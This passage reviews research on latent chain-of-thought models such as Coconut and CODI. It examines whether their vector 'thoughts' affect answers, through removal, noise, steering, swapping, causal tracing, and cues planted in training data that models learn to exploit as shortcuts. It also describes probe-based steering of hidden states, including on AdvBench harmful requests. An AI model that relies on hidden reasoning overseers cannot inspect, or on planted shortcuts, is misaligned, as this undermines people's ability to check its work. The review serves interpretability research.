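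The studies that measured accuracy agree. The table gives accuracy in percent with all latent thoughts and with none. "Perturbed Coconut" is a variant trained on a less orderly curriculum.

| Source | Base model | Method | ProsQA, with / without | GSM8K-Aug, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rizvi-Martel and colleagues | GPT-2 | Coconut | 99.0 / 99.0 | – |
| | SmolLM2-135M | Coconut | 93.3 / 92.3 | – |
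| | SmolLM2-360M | Coconut | 98.7 / 98.0 | – |
| | SmolLM2-1.7B | Coconut | 100.0 / 100.0 | – |
| *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* | GPT-2 | Coconut | 98.0 / 97.8 | 35.7 / 7.7 |
| | GPT-2 | CODI | 80.0 / 80.0 | 41.8 / 25.6 |
| | GPT-2 | Perturbed Coconut | 96.0 / 91.8 | 30.8 / 39.1 |
| | Llama-3.2-1B | Coconut | 99.6 / 99.6 | 33.2 / 12.1 |
| | Llama-3.2-1B | CODI | 99.8 / 99.8 | 44.6 / 23.5 |
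| | Llama-3.2-1B | Perturbed Coconut | 99.8 / 99.8 | 51.7 / 49.4 |

Apart from the perturbed variant on GPT-2, the largest drop in accuracy on ProsQA is one percentage point. The drop from 98.0% to 97.8% is one problem out of 500.

CODI scores 80.0% on GPT-2 with or without latent thoughts, but this is not very informative because a model that answers immediately scores about 76%, which leaves only a small gain to explain. Coconut's gain is larger, so its result is more informative. Without latent thoughts, it still scores about twenty points above the no-CoT baseline, so the entire gain remains.

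A model might give the same answer with less confidence when latent thoughts are removed, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe tracked the probability of the model's final answer as they allowed it more latent thoughts. On both logic datasets, the average probability was already close to one with no latent thoughts. They also kept all six positions but replaced each latent thought with the average for that position over the validation problems, which removes anything specific to the current problem. Accuracy on the logic datasets changed by at most 0.2 points.

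The test can detect dependence on latent thoughts. Cui and colleagues varied the number of latent steps for four methods and found that Coconut, CODI and SIM-CoT keep nearly the same accuracy on ProsQA even with zero steps, while CoLaR falls to about 50%, which is chance. Small models trained on ProsQA from scratch also lose most of their accuracy. Cui and colleagues attribute CoLaR's dependence to its strong supervision, but SIM-CoT is also strongly supervised and doesn't show this dependence on ProsQA. Their SIM-CoT model extends CODI, which may be why the two behave alike.

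Cui et al. and Rizvi-Martel et al. both call what remains a shortcut. Rizvi-Martel et al. specifically describe a model that gets the right answer in a single forward pass and then copies it through its latent thoughts. That single-pass computation may well be sound.

### Too easy a task, or a gain from training?

Dilgren and Wiegreffe offer two explanations for why some answers don't need latent thoughts. The task may be too easy to show the benefit of extra computation, or the benefit may have come from the training.

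ProntoQA looks too easy for the larger model, Llama-3.2-1B. When trained to answer immediately, the model scores 99.8%, higher than Coconut (98.8%) or CODI (93.6%) in the same replication. ProsQA is harder. Answering immediately, Llama-3.2-1B scores 87.8% and GPT-2 scores 76.0%. Something in Coconut's training must therefore make ProsQA solvable without intermediate steps at test time.

To isolate the effect of training, Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained single models to answer in three modes: immediately, after written reasoning, or after latent thoughts. A marker after the question selects the mode. The training loss is the sum of the usual losses for the three modes, weighted equally, so the modes share the same network and training data. This setup also fixes a weakness of the removal test, because the model has been trained to answer without latent thoughts.

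With Coconut as the latent method, GPT-2 scores 94.2% on ProsQA in both the immediate and latent modes. With CODI, it scores 79.8% in the immediate mode and 80.0% in the latent mode. On ProntoQA, the two modes differ by at most 0.3 points for either method and either base model. With the richer training, GPT-2 can thus answer ProsQA questions immediately and score 18 points above the ordinary no-CoT baseline.

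This is strong evidence that training produces the gain on ProsQA, but it doesn't show which part of the training is responsible. The three-mode model saw written solutions, practised latent reasoning, and trained for twice as many epochs as the no-CoT baseline. The two explanations are also compatible, because ProsQA may be easy enough to solve in a single pass once a model has learned the right computation, while that computation may be too hard to learn from answers alone.

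The three-mode results for arithmetic are harder to interpret because joint training lowers the latent mode's accuracy. Coconut on GPT-2 scores 33.1% when trained by itself, but only 22.1% in the latent mode after joint training. Without that drop of a third, the similar 22.4% in the immediate mode would suggest that latent thoughts add nothing here either. CODI on Llama drops further, from 56.0% when trained by itself to 33.7% in the latent mode, slightly below the 36.1% in its immediate mode. Cywiński and colleagues, who devised the three-mode design, got 41.6% in the latent mode and 36.7% in the immediate mode for the same combination, so it isn't settled which mode is more accurate. The extra loss on immediate answers also encourages the network to develop a direct route to the answer, more than ordinary Coconut or CODI training does. These models can show how well a network answers without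 latent thoughts after the right training, but they are weak evidence of what the ordinary models do on arithmetic.

### On arithmetic most models need them

On GSM8K-Aug, Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that Coconut on GPT-2 needs 54% of its latent thoughts for a first match and 69% for a stable match, or roughly three to four of the six. CODI on GPT-2 needs 44% and 54%. On Llama, the shares fall to 20% and 23% for Coconut and 31% and 38% for CODI. The written-reasoning models need about 98% of their steps for a first match on GPT-2 and 89% on Llama.

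The standard deviations around these averages are over 30 percentage points, or about two latent thoughts, so the models answer some problems without any latent thoughts and need all or most of them for others. Coconut's share on Llama is low because its latent thoughts can't be contributing much. It scores 35.7% in this replication, against 30.1% for a model that answers immediately.

Cui and colleagues found that arithmetic accuracy generally rises with the number of latent steps for all four methods they tested. With no latent steps, CoLaR's accuracy drops almost to zero, while CODI on Llama still gets 30%. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* reports that removing latent thoughts lowers Coconut's accuracy by 28 points on GPT-2 and 21 on Llama, and CODI's by 16 and 21 respectively.

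The study also counted the problems on which removing latent thoughts changed whether the answer was correct. Without them, Coconut on GPT-2 gets 391 problems wrong that it had got right, and 21 right that it had got wrong. For CODI, the counts are 297 and 72. CODI's latent thoughts therefore seem to cause errors on some problems that it can answer without them, though they help on about four times as many.

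Without latent thoughts, CODI on GPT-2 still scores 25.6%, well above the 16.8% that the no-CoT baseline scores in Dilgren and Wiegreffe's replication. CODI normally beats that baseline by 25 points, and about nine of those remain when latent thoughts are removed. Taken at face value, this means that training accounts for roughly a third of CODI's gain on arithmetic and latent thoughts account for the rest. The split is rough, partly because the scores come from different research groups. CODI also learned to write out solutions in its role as teacher, and if it sometimes does so when its latent thoughts are missing, the nine points overstate how well it can answer directly.

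### What a score below the baseline means

Without latent thoughts, Coconut scores 7.7% on GPT-2, less than half the no-CoT baseline's score, and 12.1% on Llama, where the baseline scores about 30%. If removing latent thoughts only took away their benefit, Coconut should score about the same as the baseline.

The probable reason is that the model was never trained for this situation, because its curriculum always put written steps, latent thoughts or both between an arithmetic question and its answer. Coconut's low score might mean that removing latent thoughts disrupts an ability it has, or that it never learned to answer directly because it could rely on them. Either way, the 28-point drop overstates what latent thoughts add beyond what GPT-2 could have learned to do without them. CoLaR's fall to nearly zero should be interpreted with the same caution, since other models of the same size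 solve many of these problems without intermediate steps.

Replacing latent thoughts with averages is a gentler test, because the model still receives six vectors of a familiar kind before it answers. In Dilgren and Wiegreffe's experiments on Llama, this lowers Coconut's accuracy by 5.8 points and CODI's by 25.0, to about 30% and 31%. Both are almost exactly at the level of the no-CoT baseline, so the models lose nearly all of their gain over it. This is good evidence that, on arithmetic, the gain comes from the problem-specific content of the latent thoughts.

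On GPT-2, replacing the latent thoughts with average vectors lowers accuracy by 26.0 points for Coconut and 31.5 for CODI, to about 7% and 11%, again below the baseline. Missing positions can't explain the drop, since all six are still present. The models may have learned to rely on the vectors in these positions, in which case average vectors could push them toward wrong answers, for instance by resembling the intermediate results of another problem.

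### The model that does better without latent thoughts

*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* includes a perturbed Coconut model as a control, to check whether patterns that earlier work had found in Coconut's latent thoughts depend on a strict sequence of training stages. The model has the usual architecture and number of latent thoughts, but each training step follows the current stage of the curriculum with probability 0.7 and uses one of the other stages with probability 0.3. On GPT-2, removing the latent thoughts raises the perturbed model's arithmetic accuracy from 30.8% to 39.1%. It solves 184 problems it had previously missed and misses 74 it had previously solved, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

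Without its latent thoughts, the perturbed model probably writes out its steps. It solves 39.1% of these problems, close to the 41.9% that the study's written-reasoning model achieves and well above the roughly 17% that a GPT-2 model solves when it answers immediately. The result therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the latent thoughts were doing harm. Ordinary Coconut leaves the fully written stage behind early in training. If the perturbed model draws on all the other stages, it keeps returning to that one, in which there are no latent thoughts and every step is in the text. Removing its latent thoughts would then recreate the conditions in which it learned to write out solutions.

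This is a conjecture from the scores, but the model's checkpoints are public, so anyone could check it by counting the words the model produces. It would also explain why the perturbed model falls from 96.0% to 91.8% on ProsQA. GPT-2 does better on arithmetic but worse on ProsQA when it writes out its steps, so a switch to writing should raise the arithmetic score and lower the ProsQA score.

The Llama results neither confirm nor refute it. Without latent thoughts, the model's arithmetic score falls from 51.7% to 49.4%, and its ProsQA score doesn't change. The 49.4% is again far too high for a model that answers immediately, and it is close to the 53.3% scored with written reasoning. The 51.7% also looks suspiciously high compared with ordinary Coconut's 33.2%, so this model may write out some steps even when it has its latent thoughts.

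If the conjecture is right, the rise on GPT-2 is little evidence of whether latent thoughts help, because it compares latent reasoning with written reasoning. The conjecture also shows why a removal test needs to control what the model writes afterwards. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues rule out this problem on ProsQA by scoring only the two options, and they get the same result for Coconut as everyone else.

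### Not needed is not the same as not used

In separate runs on ProsQA, Coconut gave the same answers with six latent thoughts as with none. The model can therefore reach these answers without latent thoughts, but it may still use the thoughts when they are present.

*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* criticises Cui and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues for treating latent thoughts as either used or bypassed. It cites earlier findings that language models often contain several circuits for the same behaviour. If one circuit stops working, another can produce the same output, so removing a component may not change the output even though the component was active.

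The problem about whether Eva is a boompus or a gerpus shows how this could happen in Coconut. Suppose the model works out "gerpus" while it reads the question. The hidden state at the opening marker, which becomes the first latent thought, could then already contain the answer, and the model could read it from there when it starts to write. Without latent thoughts, the model could still get the answer by attending to the question and the opening marker. In the normal run, it would use its latent thoughts without needing them, because they would only carry an answer it had already worked out.

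The same network could in principle search through its latent thoughts and have a single-pass computation as a backup, in which case removing the thoughts would give the same result. These experiments provide no positive evidence of such a search, and the three-mode models suggest that it would help little on ProsQA. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues propose a more modest role for latent thoughts to explain the small losses they saw in two models. Feeding the hidden state back may raise the right option's probability when it starts out too low.

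Measuring whether a model uses its latent thoughts requires changing them while leaving them in place. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's averages are a mild change of this kind, but their effect might also be hidden if the model can answer from the question alone. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* therefore amplified the directions within latent thoughts to which the model's loss is most sensitive. Strong enough amplification changed Coconut's answers on ProsQA, although removing the latent thoughts altogether had changed only one answer.

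## Do the answers change when latent thoughts are steered, swapped or corrupted?

Researchers have tested whether models use their latent thoughts by steering the thoughts in a chosen direction, swapping them between questions, adding heavy noise to them, and copying them from one run of the model into another. On ProsQA, most of these changes have little effect on models trained with Coconut or CODI, but on arithmetic they often remove most of the model's accuracy. The broadest claim that latent thoughts are inert comes from experiments that used neither ProsQA nor arithmetic.

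### Steering the model toward a cheerful tone

Zhang and colleagues used Coconut's curriculum to fine-tune four chat models of seven or eight billion parameters (Llama 3, Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Falcon 3) on ProntoQA. At test time, each model produced five latent thoughts before answering. They tested whether pushing these thoughts toward some property would give the answer that property. In one experiment, they pushed the thoughts toward a cheerful tone on questions from PersonalityEdit, a dataset that asks for opinions on various topics, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer sounded happy.

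The method first has to find a direction in the model's hidden space that corresponds to cheerfulness. Zhang and colleagues made a happy version of the questions, with an added instruction to answer cheerfully, and a neutral version. For each layer they trained a probe, a linear classifier that reads a hidden vector $e$ and estimates the probability $P(e)$ that it has a given property. If the probe is a logistic regression with weights $w$ and offset $b$, then

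$$P(e) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-(w \cdot e + b)\big)}.$$

To make an answer happier, the experimenters lower the probability of the neutral tone. They change a vector only if the probe is accurate enough in that layer and $P(e)$ exceeds a threshold $P_1$. They then look for the smallest shift that brings the probability down to a lower value $P_0$:

$$\min_{\epsilon,\, v} |\epsilon| \quad \text{such that} \quad P(e + \epsilon v) \le P_0, \quad \lVert v \rVert = 1.$$

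For a logistic probe, the solution is a step straight toward the probe's decision boundary and beyond it:

$$v = -\frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}, \qquad \epsilon = \frac{w \cdot e + b - \log\frac{P_0}{1 - P_0}}{\lVert w \rVert}.$$

The shift leaves every direction that the probe ignores untouched. In principle, it therefore changes the tone and little else.

For comparison, Zhang and colleagues prompted the models to write at most five numbered steps and steered the vectors of those tokens. In Llama 3, this raised the share of happy answers from 26% to 100%, while steering the latent thoughts raised it only from 3% to 3.75%. Qwen also showed a large contrast, with the share rising from 8% to 93.75% for written steps and from 7.5% to 9.5% for latent thoughts. The contrast was smallest in Llama 2, where the share rose from 31.25% to 46.75% for written steps and fell from 22% to 17.75% for latent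 thoughts. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, steering written steps also changed the Llama models' responses far more often than steering latent thoughts did, but the rates in Qwen were close (11.87% for written steps and 9.62% for latent thoughts).

Zhang and colleagues conclude that written steps, but not latent thoughts, function as a meaningful part of the models' reasoning. The persona experiment is weak evidence for this, because tone can carry over from one sentence to the next without any reasoning. A model that has just written five cheerful sentences will probably write a cheerful sixth, whereas steering latent thoughts produces no cheerful text to continue. Five written steps also contain many more than five tokens, so the experimenters had many more vectors to steer than they had with latent thoughts.

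The null result may also be due to the rule for when to steer. A latent thought is steered only if the probe classifies it as neutral with enough confidence, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how many latent thoughts they changed or by how much. When they plotted latent thoughts alongside the embeddings of ordinary words, the two lay far apart, so a probe trained on ordinary text might work poorly on latent thoughts.

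The most serious problem is the choice of task. The models learned to produce latent thoughts on ProntoQA, where a useful thought might record that Stella is a lorpus. That training didn't reward them for storing the tone of an opinion in those thoughts. A model that reasoned entirely in latent thoughts on ProntoQA could therefore produce the same null result on PersonalityEdit.

Fine-tuning on ProntoQA also seems to have damaged some models' ability to answer open questions. Zhang and colleagues measured the perplexity of the answers, which is higher when text is less predictable. High perplexity often indicates poor fluency. Llama 3's average was 238 with Coconut, compared with 11 for the original model. Falcon's was 57, compared with 17. Llama 2's barely changed, at 9.7 and 10.1, so poor fluency can't explain the null result in every model. But Llama 3, which provides the most striking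 contrast, also had the largest rise in perplexity.

### Swapping latent thoughts between exam questions

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues swapped thoughts between questions. They stored the steps or latent thoughts that each model produced on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a collection of four-option exam questions on many subjects. They then shuffled these steps or thoughts, so that the model answered each question after receiving those from another question. The table gives accuracy before and after the swap and the share of answers that changed, all in percent.

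| Model | Written steps, before / after | Answers changed | Latent thoughts, before / after | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8 / 43.4 | 52.8 | 60.9 / 61.0 | 17.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2 / 25.3 | 73.1 | 39.7 / 40.6 | 7.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2 / 37.3 | 62.3 | 71.3 / 69.9 | 11.4 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5 / 23.7 | 74.9 | 74.4 / 71.0 | 23.1 |

Llama 2's 75.2% with written steps may be a copying error, since it is identical to Qwen's score and almost twice Llama 2's score with latent thoughts. The overall pattern doesn't depend on this figure. Swapping written steps lowers every model's accuracy by at least 19 points, while swapping latent thoughts lowers it by at most 3.4 points.

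Written steps from another question can mislead a model as well as deprive it of help, because they are about the wrong subject and may support a particular option. A model that always followed them would score about 25%, and Llama 2 and Falcon score almost exactly that.

Swapping latent thoughts has more effect than the change in accuracy suggests. 17.9% of Llama 3's answers changed, but its score barely moved because about as many answers became right as became wrong. It isn't clear how many of these changes the swap caused, because there was no control that repeated the run with the original latent thoughts. Sampling could have changed some answers. The Coconut models also often didn't follow the requested answer format, so GPT-4o had to identify the chosen option, and it may have done so inconsistently.

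The choice of task limits this experiment too. MMLU mostly tests knowledge, and a model can recall a fact from its weights as it reads the question. The prompt for the latent condition also told the model not to give any reasoning. Latent thoughts trained to follow chains of invented categories could add little on this task, so it is unsurprising that replacing them with thoughts from another question did almost no harm.

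These two experiments show that latent thoughts trained on one narrow task have little influence on unrelated tasks. This is a reason to doubt that a few epochs of Coconut training will give a chat model a general ability to reason in vectors. The experiments provide little evidence about what the thoughts do on the tasks they were trained for, and they don't show that the models use shortcuts. Zhang and colleagues' separate experiments with biased training sets are more relevant to shortcuts. A fairer test would swap latent thoughts between arithmetic problems, in a model that was trained on arithmetic and performs poorly without those thoughts.

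### Noise a hundred times larger than the thought

Cui and colleagues tested models on the tasks they had been trained for. They let each model finish its latent thoughts, added random noise to the latent embedding, and then had the model write its answer. They drew every component of the noise from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $\sigma = 100$. In a space of $d$ dimensions, the length of such a noise vector is about

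$$\lVert \varepsilon \rVert \approx \sigma\sqrt{d} = 100 \times \sqrt{768} \approx 2{,}770$$

for GPT-2, whose latent embeddings have an average length of only 24.42. The noise is thus about 113 times as long as the vector it corrupts. For Llama-3.2-1B, with 2,048 dimensions, it is about 4,530, compared with an average of 44.08.

Both GPT-2 and Llama rescale vectors to a standard size before each attention layer, so noise of this size doesn't make values in the rest of the network grow out of control. After rescaling, the original thought makes up less than 1% of the vector's length. The test therefore amounts to replacing a latent thought with a random one, and noise ten times larger would hardly change the outcome.

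The table gives accuracy in percent without and with noise. For written reasoning, Cui and colleagues added the noise to the last token before the answer.

| Base model | Method | GSM8K, clean / noise | ProsQA, clean / noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Coconut | 36.97 / 20.61 | 99.4 / 99.4 |
| | CODI | 55.57 / 27.45 | 100.0 / 99.6 |
| | SIM-CoT | 56.03 / 10.08 | 100.0 / 97.6 |
| | CoLaR | 25.23 / 3.32 | 98.2 / 60.9 |
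| | Written reasoning | 61.74 / 0.03 | 90.6 / 0.4 |
| GPT-2 | Coconut | 34.09 / 3.79 | 97.8 / 89.0 |
| | CODI | 43.59 / 8.87 | 80.8 / 80.8 |
| | SIM-CoT | 42.23 / 7.05 | 80.6 / 75.6 |
| | CoLaR | 18.44 / 2.84 | 77.5 / 46.8 |
| | Written reasoning | 43.56 / 0.08 | 81.0 / 0.0 |

Accuracy with written reasoning collapses on every task, while most latent methods keep some of their accuracy on arithmetic and nearly all of it on ProsQA. Cui and colleagues take the remaining accuracy as a sign that the latent methods use shortcuts.

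The collapse of written reasoning under noise is a poor standard of comparison because the noise apparently broke the model's ability to write an answer, whatever it had worked out before. GPT-2 with written reasoning scores zero on ProsQA, where guessing would score about 50%. It couldn't pick the wrong option every time without knowing the right one, so it must have stopped producing usable answers.

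The position of the noise probably explains this. In written reasoning, the corrupted token comes immediately before the answer, so the model loses its most direct cue for what to write next. In Coconut, the marker that ends latent mode sits between the latent thoughts and the answer and stays intact, so the model still receives a clean signal to start answering. CoLaR's result on GPT-2 looks more like a real loss of information, because accuracy on ProsQA falls to 46.8%, close to chance.

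For arithmetic, a better baseline is a model trained to answer immediately. In Dilgren and Wiegreffe's experiments, this baseline scored about 17% on GPT-2 and 30% on Llama. With noise, CODI on Llama drops to roughly the baseline, and Coconut on Llama drops about ten points below it. On GPT-2, both methods fall well below the baseline, and Coconut loses almost nine-tenths of its accuracy. The noise therefore removes the whole advantage of latent reasoning on arithmetic, and often more. A network of the same size can do at least as well by answering directly, so the remaining accuracy doesn't require a shortcut.

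### Which thoughts does the noise reach?

The number of latent thoughts that the noise corrupts also matters. A transformer caches what its attention layers compute at each position, so that later tokens can read it without repeating the computation. Cui and colleagues add the noise after latent reasoning has finished, to "the embedding corresponding to the latent token". If this means only the last of the six thoughts, later tokens can still read the other five from the cache.

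A model could then still answer correctly despite the noise, even if it relied heavily on its latent thoughts. If earlier thoughts held the 30 and the 40 from the problem about Carmen's puzzles, and the noise destroyed only the last thought, the model could still add the two numbers as it wrote the answer. It couldn't do this if the noise reached all six thoughts and the model recomputed the cache. The description of the experiment better fits noise added to a single thought, but it doesn't rule out noise added to all six.

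The uncertainty affects arithmetic more than ProsQA. Coconut gives the same ProsQA answers without any latent thoughts, so it doesn't need intact earlier thoughts to give those answers when noise is added.

It is also unclear how much noise affects Coconut on GPT-2, because Cui and colleagues report two different ProsQA accuracies under noise. Their main results give 89.0%, but an appendix gives 97.8%, the same as without noise, and uses that figure as the baseline for a retrained Coconut that does become sensitive to noise. If 97.8% is right, the model ignores the noise completely. At 89.0%, however, noise makes it lose 44 of the 500 problems, whereas other researchers found that it loses only one when the latent thoughts are removed. Random thoughts would then do more harm than no thoughts, which could happen only if the thoughts influenced the model's answers. Different draws of noise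 or different training runs might account for the gap, but Cui and colleagues don't explain it.

### Attention as supporting evidence

In Cui and colleagues' attention maps, Coconut attends to the question on ProsQA and mostly to the latent thoughts on arithmetic. This agrees with the noise test, but the maps cover only one example per dataset. They can also miss indirect influence, because information can pass from the latent thoughts to the closing marker and from there to the answer.

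*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* measured attention more broadly, averaging over all layers and heads how much the token just before the answer attends to the question and to the latent thoughts. The GPT-2 versions of Coconut and CODI attend little to their latent thoughts on ProsQA but considerably on arithmetic, as in the two examples.

However, an untrained GPT-2 also paid significant attention to latent thoughts on ProsQA when the researchers forced it to produce them. The model had never learned to use such vectors and solved only 2.4% of the problems. High attention is therefore poor evidence that a model uses its latent thoughts. Low attention is somewhat better evidence that it doesn't, but only when combined with a test that changes the thoughts.

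### Smaller doses of noise

Noise a hundred times larger than a latent thought shows only what happens when the thought is destroyed. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Zou, Xiong and Liu, 2026) tested gradually increasing noise on GPT-2 with six latent thoughts. Coconut's arithmetic accuracy declined from the lowest noise levels onward, while its accuracy on ProsQA stayed fairly stable. Accuracy with written reasoning held up to a threshold and then dropped abruptly.

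Their explanation of the threshold is that choosing a word discards small errors. If noise changes the scores of the candidate words but not which word comes first, the model feeds back exactly the same embedding as it would have without noise. A latent thought goes back with its error included. Suppose that each step can magnify the difference between two inputs by at most a factor $L$, and that independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ enters at every step. After $M$ steps, the expected squared error satisfies

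$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert E_M \rVert^2 \le \frac{1 - L^{2M}}{1 - L^2}\, d\,\sigma^2.$$

Zou and colleagues state this as an equality, but a limit on magnification gives only an upper bound. When $L$ is 1, the bound after six steps is six times the error from a single step. When $L$ is 1.5, the bound is about 103 times the single-step error.

The experiment somewhat favours written reasoning because it adds noise to the latent model's hidden states but to the written model's states just before the output, where choosing a word can remove it immediately.

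Zou and colleagues explain the stability on ProsQA by arguing that a search can tolerate small deviations that would ruin a calculation. The removal tests support a simpler explanation, that the answers on ProsQA hardly depend on the latent thoughts.

*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* also added random noise to latent thoughts, matching its size to the typical difference between thoughts at different positions. GPT-2 maintained its performance on both tasks, so arithmetic accuracy may be less fragile than the curve from Zou and colleagues suggests, at least when the noise has no particular direction.

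### Copying latent thoughts from one run into another

Random noise can show that a model needs a latent thought, but not what the thought contributes. Causal tracing is more specific because it copies real activations from a clean run into a corrupted one. Experimenters then measure how much of the original output returns. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* adapted the technique to latent thoughts by corrupting the run with a second problem from the same dataset that has a different answer.

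Suppose the clean run uses the problem about Carmen, whose answer is 70, and the corrupted run uses the problem about cutting grass, whose answer is 300. In the patched run, the model is given the grass problem but receives activations from the Carmen run at the latent positions. If its output moves toward 70, those activations carry information that the model uses for its answer. Unlike the MMLU experiment, this swap uses a task for which the model learned to produce latent thoughts.

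The study compares the probabilities of the next token in each run with those in the clean run. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. Averaged over the tokens of the answer, the indirect effect of restoring a site $s$ is

$$\mathrm{IE}(s) = 1 - \frac{\overline{\mathrm{KL}}_{\text{patched}}}{\overline{\mathrm{KL}}_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

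A value of 1 means full recovery of the clean output, and 0 means no recovery. If the divergence were 8 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run, the effect would be 0.75. A negative value means the patch moved the output further from the clean one.

On ProsQA, restoring the question's positions brings back much of the clean output in every GPT-2 model, but restoring the latent thoughts brings back almost nothing. Restoring only the outputs of the attention layers at the latent positions has small positive effects. The content of the latent thoughts therefore contributes to the answer, but very little.

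On arithmetic, restoring all six latent thoughts together has a strong effect in GPT-2. For both Coconut and CODI, it recovers the clean output better than any other intervention compared, even though the model is still reading the wrong question. Restoring one thought at a time has only a small effect. This might mean that the information is spread over several thoughts, or that the five thoughts left from the wrong question outweigh the one restored.

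The result for Coconut doesn't carry over to Llama-3.2-1B. On arithmetic, restoring CODI's latent thoughts still recovers the output, but restoring all of Coconut's has a negligible effect, according to the study's discussion of the results. (Coconut is still listed among the models with strong recovery in a figure caption in the same appendix.) Yet removing Coconut's latent thoughts on Llama lowers accuracy by 21 points. These findings are compatible if the model needs something in the latent positions but makes little use of problem-specific content. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's results suggest the same, since replacing Coconut's thoughts with average vectors lowered accuracy on Llama by only 5.8 points.

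Even in GPT-2, recovery doesn't prove that the model reasons step by step in its latent thoughts. Causal tracing would also give a high score if those thoughts only carried an answer the model had worked out while reading the question.

Another experiment in the study makes pure carrying less likely on arithmetic. The researchers split each latent thought into three parts: the average for its position across problems, the average for its problem across positions, and the remainder, which is specific to one step of one problem. A number that stayed the same in all six thoughts would be part of the problem's average. If Carmen's 30 appeared in one thought and her 40 in another, the difference would be part of the remainder. On GPT-2, deleting the remainder lowered arithmetic accuracy more than deleting either average, and keeping only the remainder did little harm. The useful content therefore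 changes from one latent thought to the next. However, a model could encode the same finished answer differently at each position, so the changing content may not be intermediate results.

### The few directions that affect the answer

A thought can also seem inert because an experimenter has changed the wrong part of it. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* therefore looked for the directions in which a small change to a latent thought has the largest effect on the loss. For each problem $i$ and latent position $t$, it computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the thought $h_{i,t}$. It then collected these gradients in a matrix and kept the main directions that account for 95% of its "energy", the sum of its squared singular values. If the columns of $B_t$ are these directions, the intervention is

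$$h_{i,t} \leftarrow h_{i,t} + (\alpha - 1)\, B_t B_t^\top h_{i,t}.$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 0 deletes the part of the thought that lies along these directions, setting it to 1 leaves that part unchanged, and larger values, up to 100, amplify it. As a control, the study did the same with an equal number of random directions.

For Coconut on GPT-2, only about 12 of 768 directions are sensitive on ProsQA and 127 on arithmetic. A shift in some other direction, such as one chosen for its effect on tone, could easily miss them.

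On arithmetic, deleting the sensitive part of the latent thoughts lowers accuracy in every model, while deleting a random part has no noticeable effect. A random set of 127 directions contains on average $\sqrt{127/768}$, or about 41%, of a vector's length, slightly more than the sensitive part, which contains about 37%. Coconut's answers therefore depend on particular content in its latent thoughts. Amplification is less informative here, because amplifying sensitive or random directions changes answers at similar rates. At the highest setting, both produce a vector almost 40 times as long as the original thought, which could disrupt the model whatever its direction.

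The pattern is reversed on ProsQA. Deleting the sensitive part does no harm, but strongly amplifying it changes Coconut's answers significantly more often than amplifying random directions does. The size of the disturbance alone can't explain this, because amplifying the sensitive part disturbs the thought less. That part contains only 2.6% of a thought's length, so amplifying it a hundredfold produces a component about 2.6 times as long as the original thought. Twelve random directions would contain about 12.5%, so the same amplification would produce a component about 12.5 times as long as the original thought.

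*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* concludes that the influence of latent thoughts is a matter of degree. It cites two other studies from 2026 with similar implications. Li and colleagues found that influence varies across latent steps, and Chang and colleagues found that early latent thoughts can steer what follows. These findings and the amplification results contradict the general claim that latent thoughts can't change a model's output.

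This doesn't show that latent thoughts normally determine the answers on ProsQA. Amplification of up to a hundredfold takes the model far outside its training conditions, and the study acknowledges that such interventions can produce artificial effects. On Llama, for instance, the control model with pause tokens showed almost no change until a sudden jump at the highest setting. Deleting the sensitive directions is closer to the model's normal operation, and doing so doesn't reduce accuracy on ProsQA.

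## Planted shortcuts and unfamiliar problems

Cui and colleagues infer a shortcut on ProsQA from removal and noise tests, but these tests can't rule out a sound single-pass computation. Researchers can look for shortcuts more directly by planting a cue in the training data, removing or reversing it at test time, and checking whether the model's answers follow it. This shows what a model can learn to exploit under a given training method. To see what a model has learned to exploit from ordinary data, researchers can instead change the test problems so that the dataset's own regularities no longer predict the answer.

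### A bias toward option C

Zhang and colleagues planted two cues while training Llama 3 8B Instruct with Coconut's curriculum. The curriculum starts from written solutions, so they had GPT-4o write a solution of up to six steps for each question. Training lasted six epochs (passes through the data), one per curriculum stage.

The first planted cue was in MMLU, a collection of four-option exam questions. In the altered training set, option C was correct about 75% of the time, while the test set remained balanced. The resulting model was slightly less accurate than one trained on balanced data, and about 70% of its wrong answers were C, compared with about 30% for the other model.

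A model with no preference would choose C in about 25% of its errors, because C is incorrect on three quarters of the questions and an unbiased model would choose it in one third of its errors on those. A rate of 30% is therefore close to neutral, and 70% is a strong bias.

However, the bias doesn't mean that the model stopped using the content of the questions. Suppose the model is torn between A and C on a question $x$, and the other three options share the remaining 25% of correct answers equally. On the training data, the odds are

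$$\frac{P(C \mid x)}{P(A \mid x)} = \frac{P(x \mid C)}{P(x \mid A)} \times \frac{0.75}{0.083} \approx 9 \times \frac{P(x \mid C)}{P(x \mid A)},$$

where $P(x \mid C)$ is the probability of seeing this question when C is correct. The best policy on the training data is to choose C unless the content favours A by more than nine to one. Any model that learns to predict these answers is under the same pressure, with or without latent thoughts. A model that always chose C would score only 25% on the balanced test, so the small loss of accuracy suggests that the content still decided most of the answers.

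### A passage about the answer

The second cue had a much larger effect. HotpotQA consists of open-ended questions that require combining several facts. For each question, GPT-4o wrote a passage of at least 400 words about the correct answer, without revealing that it was the answer. Zhang and colleagues trained one model on questions preceded by these passages and another on questions without them. They then tested both on 3,000 questions in three versions. The table gives approximate accuracies in percent.

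| Training data | Passage about the right answer | No passage | Passage about a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without passages | just over 60 | just over 60 | just over 60 |
| With passages | near 100 | 13 | near 0 |

The model trained with passages learned a shortcut. Its answers follow a known cue even when the cue is wrong, and its accuracy drops sharply when the cue is missing.

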